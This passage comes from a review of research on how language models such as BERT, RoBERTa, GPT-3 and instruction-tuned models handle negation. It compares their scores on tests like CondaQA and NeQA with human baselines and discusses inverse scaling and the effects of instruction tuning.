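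Gubelmann and Handschuh got one of their best results from RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT trained on ten times as much text. After further training on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia, it repeated the verb in about 52% of affirmative items and 8% of negated ones. They conclude that most of the models they tested do respond to negation.

The 8% is an average over easier and harder items. RoBERTa repeated the excluded verb about 14% of the time when that verb was its top prediction, compared with less than 3% when the verb was a less likely prediction. For the larger BERT, which also had further training, the figures were almost 40% and about 2%. Both models made errors mainly when the excluded word was the one they would have predicted anyway. "Bird" after "A robin is not a" is such a word. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather between the two halves of the item also raised RoBERTa's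 error rate to about 30%.

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of this work and found that the affirmative and negated items differed in more than the negation. The affirmative items used "tries to" and the negated ones "doesn't like to", and words such as "so" and "however" were clues to the answer. Small additions also had large effects. With "She likes to", RoBERTa-large repeated the verb in 44% of affirmative items and 27% of negated ones, a difference of 17 points. With "She really likes to", the figures were 94% and 25%, a difference of 69 points.

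The scoring was also flawed, because if a model doesn't repeat a verb even in the affirmative version, its failure to repeat the verb after a negation is not evidence that it understands negation. Kletz and colleagues kept only verbs that the model did repeat in affirmative items, such as "smoke" in "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to". Then they negated the first sentence, the second or both. One negation rules out "smoke", but two make it natural again, so a model that merely avoids repetition whenever the text contains "not" will fail. They also replaced "not" with "very" to check whether any extra word would disturb the prediction.

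Of the four models tested, only RoBERTa-large behaved roughly as it should. The smaller BERT mostly ignored the negation. The larger BERT did reasonably well with one negation but failed the checks, which casts doubt on its success in the earlier test. Even RoBERTa-large still ranked the impossible verb first in many items. Supplying a context therefore helps some models, but a lack of context doesn't explain all of the errors.

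A model's internal representations can contain information about "not" even when the model predicts the wrong word. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) trained a simple program to tell whether a sentence contained "not" using only the numbers with which a model represents one other word, such as "leave" in "She did not leave". The program was right 72% to 77% of the time for BERT and RoBERTa, where guessing would give 50%. It did slightly better with words inside the scope of the negation than with words outside it at the same distance from "not". But they found a similar advantage when they tested for other words in the same clause, so the models may represent clauses in general rather than the scope of negation specifically.

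### Other models and larger sets of sentences

In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reproduced Ettinger's figures for BERT and tested other models on the same sentences, including RoBERTa, T5 (which fills gaps in text) and GPT-2 (which predicts from left to right). Every other model except a compressed copy of BERT scored above zero on the simple negated sentences.

The improvement is mostly an illusion. A model chooses between only two endings, so we can calculate from its accuracy how often it chose the noun's own category, such as "bird" for "robin". That category is correct in affirmative sentences but wrong in negated ones.

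| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Chose own category, affirmative | Chose own category, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | 66.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| T5-XL | 66.7% | 27.8% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 66.7% |

RoBERTa-large chose the noun's own category in two thirds of the sentences, with or without "not". Its accuracy gap is 33 points, compared with BERT's 100, but the gap is smaller because RoBERTa-large identifies the categories less accurately. Lialin and colleagues still credit it with some sensitivity to negation, because adding "not" changed its prediction in 33% of cases. One version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, changed its prediction in only 5.5%. For example, it predicted "vegetable" for both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a".

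Not every model shared BERT's success on the natural sentences. GPT-2 XL preferred the true ending in six of the eight negated sentences, but the base version of T5 did so in only one. Punctuation also affected accuracy. On another of Ettinger's tests, BERT's accuracy was 53% with a period at the end of the sentence and 3% without one, and Lialin and colleagues saw a similar trend on the negation sentences.

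Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) expanded the test in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*. They used a fixed template to make 770 pairs like the ones about robins, had GPT-3 write another 750, and tested 22 models. The larger BERT had included the right category among its five most likely words for all 18 of the original affirmative sentences. It did so for 65% and 54% of those in the new sets, which suggests that the original nouns were easy.

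Adding "not" also changed the models' predictions more often on the larger sets. It changed the larger BERT's top word in a third of the original pairs, 54% of the template pairs and 40% of the pairs that GPT-3 had written. GPT-3's top word changed in every pair. These results show that models react to "not" more often than the small set suggested, but like the answer change rate, they don't measure whether the models react correctly.

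Shivagunde and colleagues also calculated the statistical power of the original set, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference. Its power to tell the two best models apart was 0.01, compared with 1.00 for the set that GPT-3 wrote. This is a good reason to ignore rankings of models on 18 sentences. The low power doesn't undermine Ettinger's main result, because a drop from 18 right answers to none is far too large to be chance, but it is still unclear how far that drop extends to other sentences.

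### What a person would write after "A robin is not a"

The closest human equivalent of BERT's task is completing a sentence, but "A robin is not a" has no single right ending. Ettinger calls such beginnings "highly unconstraining", so she measured accuracy by whether a completion was true rather than whether people would supply it.

Using "tree" as the true ending makes the test stricter than it looks. Someone completing the sentence might well write "sparrow" or "penguin", because people could confuse those with a robin, but hardly anyone would write "tree". A model that predicted people's completions perfectly would therefore give "tree" a tiny probability, and it would pass the test only if it gave "bird" an even smaller one.

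For models that read from left to right, "bird" is also a reasonable next word after "A robin is not a", because the sentence could truthfully continue "bird of prey". Ettinger's test ruled out this continuation for BERT by putting a period after the hidden word, but GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it.

Even people often miss the expected word. Shivagunde and colleagues asked two people to complete 100 sentences from each of their new sets, and the answers matched the expected word 58.5% of the time for the template sentences and 45.5% for the sentences GPT-3 wrote. The best model reached about 40% on each set. Zhou and colleagues tested newer models by comparing the average score of many acceptable endings with the average score of many unacceptable ones. This greatly improved accuracy on negated prompts, so part of the measured weakness comes from requiring one particular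 word.

The larger BERT still made an error when it ranked "A robin is not a robin" first. But BERT's gap of 100 points can't be used to calculate the difference in gaps, because there is no human score for the same task to subtract from it. Fischler's participants judged finished sentences, while BERT filled in missing words.

### Word probabilities and the N400

Ettinger chose these sentences because the N400, an early brain response that is smaller for more expected words, follows a different pattern from people's considered answers. That difference made the sentences likely to expose a model that relies on simple associations. BERT's preferences resemble the N400 pattern.

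| Sentences | Smaller N400 | Larger BERT preferred |
|---|---|---|
| "A robin is a..." | True ending | True ending, 18 of 18 |
| "A robin is not a..." | False ending | False ending, 18 of 18 |
| Natural, affirmative | True ending | True ending, 6 of 8 |
| Natural, negated | True ending | True ending, 8 of 8 |
| Less natural, affirmative | True ending | True ending, 6 of 8 |
| Less natural, negated | No difference | False ending, 8 of 8 |

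BERT and the N400 differ most clearly in the last row, where truth made no difference to the N400 but BERT preferred the false ending every time. Otherwise, BERT errs in the same cases as this early brain response. People later judge the sentences correctly, but BERT had no such later stage in this test, so its errors don't show that it is worse than people at the early stage it was tested on.

Research on ordinary sentences makes the resemblance less surprising. *So Cloze yet so Far* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2021) used brain recordings from 334 people at nine laboratories to compare how well the N400's size is predicted by a word's cloze probability (how often people complete the sentence with that word) and by its surprisal according to a language model. Surprisal from GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT predicted the N400 better than cloze probability did. The results suggest that the N400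 follows the statistics of text quite closely, although the experiment was not designed to test negation.

"Few" and "rarely" provide a more direct test because they work much like negation. "Few prosecutors accuse defendants" implies that most prosecutors don't. In experiments by Urbach and Kutas, a typical word such as "defendants" produced a smaller N400 brain response than an untypical one such as "sheriffs", whichever quantifier came before it. But the typical word was somewhat less expected after "few" and "rarely" than after "most" and "often", so the quantifiers affected the response without reversing which word was more expected.

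Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, ran the same sentences through two recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time. Both networks assigned lower surprisal to "defendants" than to "sheriffs", in line with the human responses. Neither showed a statistically significant change in the surprisal of the typical words when "few" replaced "most" or "rarely" replaced "often", although the human response did change, even within the first half second. But the human effect was small, and the better network predates BERT, so the result may not hold for later models.

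## Question-answering tests that people also took

Researchers can give people and models the same reading test and mark both against the same key. This allows a direct comparison between them, which BERT's errors about robins did not. The largest such test of negation is CondaQA, which Ravichander and colleagues published in 2022.

### One passage and its edits

CondaQA has 14,182 questions about 1,289 passages from Wikipedia. The passages are about 130 words long and together contain 219 different negation cues, from "not" to "in the absence of". A paid worker picked a passage, edited it in three ways and wrote at least three questions about what the negated statement implied. The worker then answered each question for the original passage and for each edited version.

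One passage is about a musician named Parsons, whose house burned down in 1973. The question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. In this table, the original and the scope edit are shortened versions of the real ones, and the other two rows are invented examples of what a worker might write.

| Version | Statement | Could he use the guitar? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nearly everything burned, with the exception of a guitar and a car | Yes |
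| Paraphrase | Almost nothing but a guitar and a car survived | Yes |
| Scope edit | Nearly everything burned, including a guitar, with the exception of a car | No |
| Affirmative edit | Everything burned, including a guitar and a car | No |

A reader who only noticed "exception" near "guitar" would answer yes to both the original and the scope edit. A reader who gets the scope right must still infer that the owner can play the guitar because it survived a fire.

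Many questions need longer inferences. One passage quotes a biographer's opinion that Disraeli's "dislike of the commonplace would not allow him to accept" his middle-class birth. The question is whether a biography that explored his upbringing would have flattered him. Someone who gets this wrong may have understood "would not" but misjudged how Disraeli would have felt about the biography.

To measure human performance, five people answered every question in the parts of CondaQA reserved for scoring. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed, apart from some "don't know" questions that they checked themselves, and discarded 1,430 items. They then marked each person's answer against the most common answer among the other four. People were right 91.94% of the time. Their group consistency, the share of questions for which they got all four versions right, was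 81.58%.

This procedure sets a minimum for the human score. People score 100% on a question if all five agree and 80% if four do. The researchers had already removed questions that divided people more than that, so apart from the "don't know" questions, no question could bring the human score below 80%. They did not remove questions for being hard for models.

### The scores of 2022

The best model was a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, trained on 20 other collections of questions and then on CondaQA's own training questions. Its accuracy was 73.26%, almost 19 points below people's, and its group consistency was 42.18%, about 39 points below.

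Group consistency magnifies differences in accuracy. Random errors at these two accuracy rates would produce a difference of about 43 points in group consistency, so the second figure isn't additional evidence of trouble with negation.

### Accuracy with and without the negation

To compute the difference in gaps (the model's accuracy gap minus people's), we need separate scores for negated and affirmative passages. Ravichander and colleagues report a single accuracy score for people across all four versions, so we can't compute the difference for any model.

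In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) trained four models on CondaQA and scored them separately on each version of the passages.

| Model | Original, negated | Affirmative edit | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 44.8% | 47.3% | 2.5 points |
| BERT, larger | 49.4% | 47.8% | −1.6 points |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 50.1% | 44.1% | −6.0 points |
| RoBERTa, larger | 66.6% | 65.6% | −1.0 point |

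Three of the four models did slightly better on the negated passages, but that doesn't mean they process negation well. A model that isn't affected by an edit gives the same answer to both versions, so when the right answers differ, it gets one wrong, which can be either version. The larger RoBERTa got both the original and the affirmative edit right for only 45.8% of questions.

People's consistency scores give a range for the gap between their accuracy on the affirmative edits and on the originals. They got both the original and its paraphrase right 93.65% of the time, so they got the original right at least that often. They got both the original and the affirmative edit right 88.22% of the time. Together, these figures mean that people did somewhere between 0.9 points better and 11.8 points worse on the affirmative edits than on the originals. The larger RoBERTa's gap was −1 point, so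 its gap minus people's could be anything from about −2 to +11 points. This range is approximate because people's consistency scores cover only questions with all four versions, while RoBERTa's accuracy covers the whole test.

Better evidence comes from 1,080 questions whose right answer changes when the negation is removed. UnifiedQA changed its answer on only 43.5% of them, while random yes-or-no guesses would have changed about half the time. Ravichander and colleagues don't report this figure for people, but we can estimate a minimum. If the 1,080 questions come from the 1,402 that count toward group consistency, people made an error on at most 165 of them, and so changed their answers correctly at least about 85% of the time.

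On this measure, the negation affected the model's answers much less than people's. But the model may have overlooked small edits of any kind. It also had trouble with scope edits, which keep the negation cue. Among questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, it got 91% right when the scope edit left the answer unchanged and 63% right when the edit changed it. CondaQA has no edits unrelated to negation, such as a different date, so it can't show whether the model notices those more often.

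### CondaQA scores since 2022

Larger models with instruction tuning have done better than the GPT-3 of 2022, but those tested up to 2025 still scored well below people. The most recent scores for large models come from Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* They tested two models on the whole development set and a wider group on a smaller sample of it. Tan and Blanco tested small Llama models in 2026.

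| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy | Group consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Development and test sets | 91.9% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3 | Test set | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| InstructGPT, with examples and written reasoning | Test set | 66.3% | 27.3% |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | Test set | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Test set | 48.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Test set | 58.9% | 14.8% |
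| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Development set | 78.8%* | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | Development set | 72.4%* | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | Sample | 70.5%* | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Sample | 67.5%* | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sample | 70.2%* | 54.0% |

*Accuracy on the original passages only; the other accuracy figures cover all four versions.

Gemini's group consistency of 54%, the highest in the table, is only 12 points above UnifiedQA's score from 2022, although UnifiedQA had trained on CondaQA questions and Gemini answered without examples. Claude Opus 4.1 was less accurate than Llama 3.3, an older model, and about as accurate as InstructGPT with written reasoning. This ranking would be surprising if CondaQA mainly measured how well a model handles negation.

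Some of the missing points probably come from the questions themselves. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for the same Wikipedia passages. They kept a question if one of the researchers approved it and at least two of three people agreed on its answer. On the original passages, Claude Opus 4.1 got 80.3% of the new questions right, compared with 67.5% of the old ones, and o3-mini got 83.4%, compared with 68.5%. The passages contained the same negations, so the extra difficulty came from the workers' questions, which were also considerably longer. Group consistency rose by 2 points for Claude but fell by more than 14 for Gemini.

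Gill and colleagues also asked researchers in the field to judge a sample of the original material. The researchers considered only 58% of the questions and 61% of the scope edits valid under CondaQA's guidelines. Gill and colleagues still regard the material as sound, and a question can have a clear answer even if it breaks a guideline. But an answer marked wrong may not always reflect a failure to understand negation.

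The small models' scores varied somewhat with the type of negation cue. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 56.4% on passages with affixal cues such as "unhappy", 60.5% with single words such as "not", and 67.5% with phrases such as "no longer". The larger RoBERTa also did worst on affixal cues, but did better with single words than with phrases.

Training settings can affect accuracy more than any of this. Tan and Blanco measured an accuracy of 54.1% for the larger RoBERTa after training it on CondaQA, while Rezaei and Blanco measured 64.9% for the same model on the same test. Further training aimed at negation raised accuracy to about 68% in both studies.

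### Prompts that ask for a wrong answer

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) negated the instruction but not the question. They took 300 items from each of nine existing tests and gave them to models twice, once with a prompt such as "Complete the sentence with the appropriate ending" and once asking for "an inappropriate ending". In an invented example, the sentence is "The plant died because" and the two endings are "nobody watered it" and "the radio was on". The first ending is right under the original prompt and the second under the negated one.

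GPT-3 averaged about 50% over the original and negated prompts, on all nine tests and at every size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. A model that ignored the negation would average exactly 50%, for example by scoring 80% on the original prompts and 20% on the negated ones.

Random guessing also averages 50%, even with more than two options. With four options, for example, a guesser is right 25% of the time when asked for the correct answer and 75% of the time when asked for any incorrect one. The separate scores show that guessing isn't the main explanation, because larger models did better on the original prompts and worse on the negated ones. Instruction tuning didn't solve the problem. Giving GPT-3 a few worked examples raised the average clearly above 50% only for factual questions.

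For comparison, Jang and colleagues recruited three 13-year-olds. They chose this age because they expected even children that young to find the negated prompts easy. The children took three of the nine tests: picking a cause or effect, finishing a passage and answering factual questions. Each test had 50 items with the original prompt and 50 different ones with the negated prompt.

Even with the best method for improving them, the models scored an average of 31.3 points below the children. Since the models averaged around 50%, the children probably averaged a little over 80%. Jang and colleagues don't separate the children's scores on original and negated prompts, so again we can't compute the difference in gaps.

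We can still work out when negated prompts must have lowered a model's accuracy more than the children's. If the children averaged 81% across the original and negated prompts, their accuracy fell by at most 38 points, from 100% on the original prompts to 62% on the negated ones. A model that averages 50% has a larger drop than that if it gets more than 69% of the original prompts right.

This makes the study stronger evidence than CondaQA for comparing models with people, but it supports a narrower claim. It tested few children, and its models date from 2022 or earlier. All nine negated prompts used "incorrect", "inappropriate", "unnatural" or a similar word with a negative prefix, so they didn't test "not" or "never". Asking for a wrong answer is also unusual. A child can treat the request as a game, but a model is trained to continue ordinary text, which rarely contains a question followed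 by a deliberate mistake.

### How test conditions change people's scores

People's scores on a test depend on who takes it and under what conditions. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) reported that people understood short puzzle statements better than several language models did. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to 120 new participants and to newer models, and reached the opposite conclusion in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*.

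One puzzle states that Cleo kissed Alice and that Mary kissed them both, then asks, "was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is "no", because no statement mentions anyone kissing Mary. The examples that Rakshit and colleagues print contain no negation cue. Answering "no" to an affirmative question doesn't require interpreting a negated sentence, so the dispute is useful for understanding human baselines but isn't evidence about negation.

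| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People in the 2024 study | About 90% |
| New participants, statements and question shown together | 85.2% |
| New participants, question shown after the statements | 73.0% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |

GPT-4 scored higher than the new group of people who couldn't reread the statements and lower than the new group who could. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the version without rereading because people usually hear or read a sentence only once. But people who can reread seem the fairer comparison, because a model has the whole text available when it answers, and hiding the statements from people also tests their memory. The people who could reread did better than all the models in the 2024 study, which agrees with that study's conclusion, but worse than the two newer models.

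The two groups who could reread also differed, by about 5 points. Rakshit and colleagues point out that the 2024 team had counted two very easy check questions, such as whether a red door is red. But these made up only 5% of the trials, so even if everyone got them right, leaving them out would lower a score of 90% only to about 89.5%. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as motivation, fatigue or the choice of participants.

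Marking errors had put the models at a disadvantage as well. Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to check the 2024 team's marks on 840 longer answers that models had written. At least 80% of the checkers had to agree before a mark changed. The check changed 191 marks from wrong to correct and 54 from correct to wrong.

Another problem was that the answer key counted some reasonable guesses as failures of comprehension. In 40% of the puzzles, the verb described something people often do to each other, such as kissing or hugging, so someone might suppose that Alice kissed Mary back. People and the weakest models made more errors on these puzzles. Reasonable answers to negative yes/no questions such as "Isn't it raining?" could also be marked wrong.

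In CondaQA, practice and the layout of the task probably raised people's scores. Workers had to pass a 12-question exam before contributing. The people who supplied the human baseline answered 60 questions at a time about five passages and their edits, so they could see what had changed between versions, whereas the models answered about each version separately. The human baseline of Jang and colleagues may instead be too low, because it came from 13-year-olds and adults would probably do better.

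Whether the answer key comes from experts or a crowd also matters. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (*Language in vivo vs. in silico*, 2025) compared how well 80 people and ChatGPT-4 judged whether sentences were grammatical, using linguists' verdicts as the key. People scored 76% and ChatGPT-4 80%, but the model was ahead only on the grammatical sentences. A quarter of the sentences depended on the scope of a negation. For example, "The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism" is ungrammatical because "ever" is outside the scope of "no". A low human score on such a test may mean only that people disagree with linguists. When Rakshit and colleagues asked their participants to rate seven difficult sentences, the average rating conflicted with the linguists' verdict on six.

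CondaQA has the opposite problem, because its answer key mostly records what crowd workers agreed on. A model that noticed an implication most of them missed would lose a point.

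## Effects of model size and instruction tuning

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, but in 2022 researchers found that they could do worse on negated questions. Jang and colleagues found this using prompts that asked for a wrong answer, and entrants to a public contest found it using questions with the word "not". Testing many models on the same questions shows whether the weakness shrinks as models grow or takes a different kind of training to remove.

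### NeQA and the Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. It attracted 99 entries, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners. Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang created one of them, NeQA, by taking multiple-choice questions containing "is" from an existing collection and using a simple program to add "not" after that word. In one of the 300 items, the model must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon".

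Small models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Many series of models, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the models from Anthropic, fell below 50% once training used more than about 10²² calculations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models were answering an easier question, the same one without the negation. In their account, small models guess because they can't handle the multiple-choice format, while larger models can handle it and choose "dog" because they have learned that beagles are dogs.

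Some of the Anthropic models had further training as chatbots, which evidently didn't prevent the problem. But the organizers gave them the questions without the dialogue format used in that training, which may have affected their scores.

Crowd workers, who could look things up online, gave the expected answer to 98% of a sample of the items, so their accuracy on the affirmative versions could be at most about 2 points higher.

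Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, expanded NeQA to 1,718 questions and tested models on the affirmative and negated versions of 100 of them. The largest GPT-3 got 76% of the affirmative questions right and 33% of the negated ones, a gap of 43 points. That suggests GPT-3's gap is about 40 points larger than people's, but this is a rough estimate because the crowd workers answered a different set of questions. The researchers also drew their 100 from questions that larger models answered better than smaller ones in the affirmative version, which probably made the models' gap larger than usual.

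### Examples, hints and written reasoning

Zhang and colleagues gave the negated questions to four families of models in several ways. This table shows the accuracy of the GPT-3 models, in order of size, and of three later versions of the largest one that had further training.

| Model | Question alone | With examples | With a hint | With examples and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 54% | 51% | 55% | 48% |
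| GPT-3 babbage | 54% | 55% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-3 curie | 36% | 51% | 35% | 53% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 33% | 22% | 51% | 65% |
| text-davinci-001 | 31% | 9% | 49% | 89% |
| text-davinci-002 | 56% | 79% | 88% | 98% |
| text-davinci-003 | 71% | 80% | 86% | 98% |

Given only the question, larger GPT-3 models scored lower. Adding worked examples without reasoning lowered the largest model's score further, to 22%, and text-davinci-001 scored only 9%. Since every question had two options, a score of 9% means the model chose the answer that would be correct without the negation 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn the format of a task from examples more readily than they learn how questions relate to answers. If so, the examples made text-davinci-001 better at answering the affirmative question instead of the negated one.

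Examples that included written reasoning reversed the trend. GPT-3's accuracy rose with size, from 48% to 65%, and the two newest models reached 98%, the same as the crowd workers on the original NeQA.

When the models with further training are given only the question, their scores fall and then rise, which Zhang and colleagues call U-shaped scaling. But the rise comes between versions of davinci that differ in training and, as far as is known, not in size. There is less evidence that size alone can reverse the decline. With a hint, GPT-3 improved from 35% to 51% between its two largest sizes. On the original NeQA, the largest version of Google's PaLM did slightly better than the next largest, but still worse than the smallest.

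The results also varied between model families. With examples and written reasoning, Cohere's models improved from 47% to 75% as they grew. The Jurassic models scored 49%, 53% and 51%, which Zhang and colleagues also describe as a positive trend, but with 100 questions, differences that small could easily be chance.

### How two skills can produce a U-shape

Zhang and colleagues explain the U-shape by dividing the task into two skills, answering the affirmative question and detecting the negation. They found that the first skill improves fairly steadily with model size, while the second stays no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes and then improves quickly.

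Let *q* be a model's accuracy on the affirmative questions and *d* its accuracy at telling affirmative questions from negated ones. Guessing gives a *d* of 0.5, so the share of negations that the model really detects is

*n* = (*d* − 0.5) / 0.5

With two options, a model can get a negated question right in two ways. It can have the right answer to the affirmative question and reverse it, or it can have the wrong answer and fail to reverse it. Adding the two gives

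accuracy on negated questions = *qn* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *n*)

The following invented figures show the result for five models of increasing size.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy (*q*) | Telling versions apart (*d*) | Negations detected (*n*) | Negated accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 points |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 0% | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 | 70% | 55% | 10% | 34% | 36 points |
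| 4 | 80% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 30 points |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 8 points |

Model 3 has the right affirmative answer 70% of the time but detects only 10% of negations. It reverses a right answer in 7% of cases (0.7 × 0.1) and leaves a wrong answer unchanged in 27% (0.3 × 0.9), so it scores 34%. This is 16 points lower than model 1's score, even though model 3 is better at both skills.

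The formula can also be written as

accuracy on negated questions − 0.5 = 2(*q* − 0.5)(*n* − 0.5)

Learning more facts lowers a model's score while it detects fewer than half of the negations, and raises the score once it detects more than half. A series of models therefore shows only a decline if none of them reaches this turning point, and only a rise if all of them are past it. A hint can move the turning point. With a hint, the largest GPT-3 told the two versions apart with 83% accuracy, up from 53%.

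The formula predicts the direction of the trend better than it predicts the actual scores. Without a hint, text-davinci-002 got 94% of affirmative questions right and told the two versions apart 95% of the time. From those figures, the formula predicts 85% on the negated questions, but the model scored 56%. For text-davinci-003, the formula predicts 93%, but the model scored 71%. Zhang and colleagues say they meant to explain trends, not to predict exact performance. The shortfall suggests that answering negated questions also requires a third skill. A model can detect a "not" when asked about it and still fail to apply it when choosing an answer.

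Researchers also tested why the ability to detect negation might develop late. They trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on review sentences followed by "This does suggest it is" and a verdict, "good" or "bad". A small share of the sentences used "does not suggest" instead. When 1 sentence in 10,000 was negated, larger models did worse on the negated version. At 1 in 1,000, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1 in 100, larger models did better. Training for longer had a similar effect to increasing model size. Models gain little from learning the rare negated case while they are still learning the common one.

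This shows that rarity can cause inverse scaling, but not that it did in GPT-3. Negation is far more common in ordinary English than in any of these experiments. Negated quiz questions are much less common, so rarity may still explain the results on NeQA.

### InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

Instruction tuning, like written reasoning, can reverse the trend. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) first tested models without instruction tuning. Among GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, size made almost no difference on tests of inference with negation, but larger models did worse at completing negated facts.

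In the same study, InstructGPT, which had been trained to follow instructions, scored 18 to 37 points higher than GPT-3 on five of six classification tests. In one test, the model must judge whether a caption makes another statement true, false or neither, with "not" added to one or both. GPT-3 got 27% right, less than the 33% expected from guessing, and InstructGPT got 64%. A prompt that drew attention to the negation added another 3 points on this test.

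InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on the sixth test, scoring 47% against 54%. The test includes items such as whether "The man does not own a dog" implies "The man does not own a mammal". It doesn't, since he might own a cat. Truong and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT saw that owning a dog implies owning a mammal and wrongly applied the same inference to the negated sentences.

Instruction tuning didn't help with sentence completion. Given "Ibuprofen isn't a type of", a model should avoid words such as "medicine" and "painkiller". Truong and colleagues took each model's five most likely words and measured what share of their combined probability went to listed wrong answers. That share was 8% for a 6-billion-parameter model, 17% for GPT-3 and 20% for InstructGPT. However, a model that completes the sentence with nonsense also does well on this measure, a flaw the researchers partly acknowledge.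 Better knowledge of what ibuprofen is could therefore account for some of the larger models' errors.

The comparison has two other limits. The "GPT-3" in these tests was text-davinci-001, which already had some instruction tuning, so the experiment compares a model with some tuning to one with more. The classification tests also had no scores for matching affirmative questions. A model that scores below chance may not have been doing the task at all, so InstructGPT's gains could come from being better at this kind of question, with or without "not".

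### When "never" comes to mean "false"

For *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) used WordNet, a database of English words and how they relate, to generate 381,300 short statements. About two thirds are negated and the rest are affirmative. A model has to label each one true or false. True statements come from real relationships, such as bills being part of birds, and false ones from replacing a word at random.

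The table gives accuracy for T5 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5, and for LLaMA and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained further as a chat assistant. The sentences are examples of each type, and the answers shown apply to the whole collection except statements about opposites, which make up about 5% of it.

| Type of statement | Right answer | T5 | Flan-T5 | LLaMA 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
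| "Bills are commonly part of birds" | True | 96.6% | 86.1% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| "Bills are commonly part of human bodies" | False | 0.4% | 94.6% | 10.6% | 78.0% |
| "Bills are never part of birds" | False | 2.8% | 96.1% | 12.2% | 85.1% |
| "Bills are never part of human bodies" | True | 99.8% | 6.2% | 90.2% | 2.6% |

The models without instruction tuning answered "true" to nearly everything, so their scores of 90% and more on the last row are no evidence that they can process "never". The tuned models could tell true affirmative statements from false ones, but they answered "false" to nearly every negated statement, true or false.

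Flan-T5 got only 22% right on one group of negated statements about opposites, such as "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context". All the statements in the group were true.

Instruction tuning also changed the accuracy gap between affirmative and negated statements in a misleading way. With the true and false types weighted equally, T5 scored 49% on affirmative statements and 51% on negated ones, a gap of about −3 points. Flan-T5 scored 90% and 51%, a gap of 39 points. The gap grew because tuning improved the affirmative score, while the average negated score stayed the same. From LLaMA to Vicuna, the gap went from −3 to 37 points, though Vicuna also did somewhat worse on negated statements.

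Two native English speakers judged 220 of the sentences, and their answers matched the key 91% and 89% of the time. García-Ferrero and colleagues don't separate these scores by negation. But if about two thirds of the sample was negated and the less accurate person made every error there, that person was right on about 84% of negated statements and all of the affirmative ones, a gap of 16 points at most. Flan-T5's gap was more than twice that. The sentences were odd for people as well as models, since the judges considered only 20% and 46% of them plausible things to say.

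García-Ferrero and colleagues then trained Flan-T5 and Vicuna on 268,505 of the statements and tested them on others. Accuracy rose to 94% and 96%, above that of the human judges. But the skill transferred poorly:

- Vicuna trained only on affirmative statements got about 6% of negated ones right, and Vicuna trained only on negated statements got 4.5% of affirmative ones right.
- Training on affirmative statements plus negations of the main clause gave 96% on more statements of that kind, but 35% when the negation applied to only part of the clause, as in "Bricks are made of clay in no context".
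- Training on one kind of relationship, such as synonyms, did not carry over reliably to the others.

The researchers conclude that the models learned patterns in the data rather than negation in general. That is probably right for the second and third results. The first result is weaker evidence, because a model can't learn what difference "never" makes from training examples that all contain the word or all lack it.

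### Size among newer models and in other languages

*Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, all instruction-tuned, in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian, and found that larger models generally did better. The researchers gave each model a short text and asked whether a statement followed from it, then whether the statement's negation did. They left out statements that the text neither supported nor contradicted, so the two correct answers were always opposites.

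Llama with 3 billion parameters gave opposite answers to 49–81% of pairs, depending on the language and the type of text. With 70 billion parameters, the range was 79–95%. Qwen improved from 38–65% at its smallest size to 70–93% at its largest, but the middle-sized Mistral did worse than the smallest on several tests. Size mattered more for factual statements based on Wikipedia than for statements about image captions.

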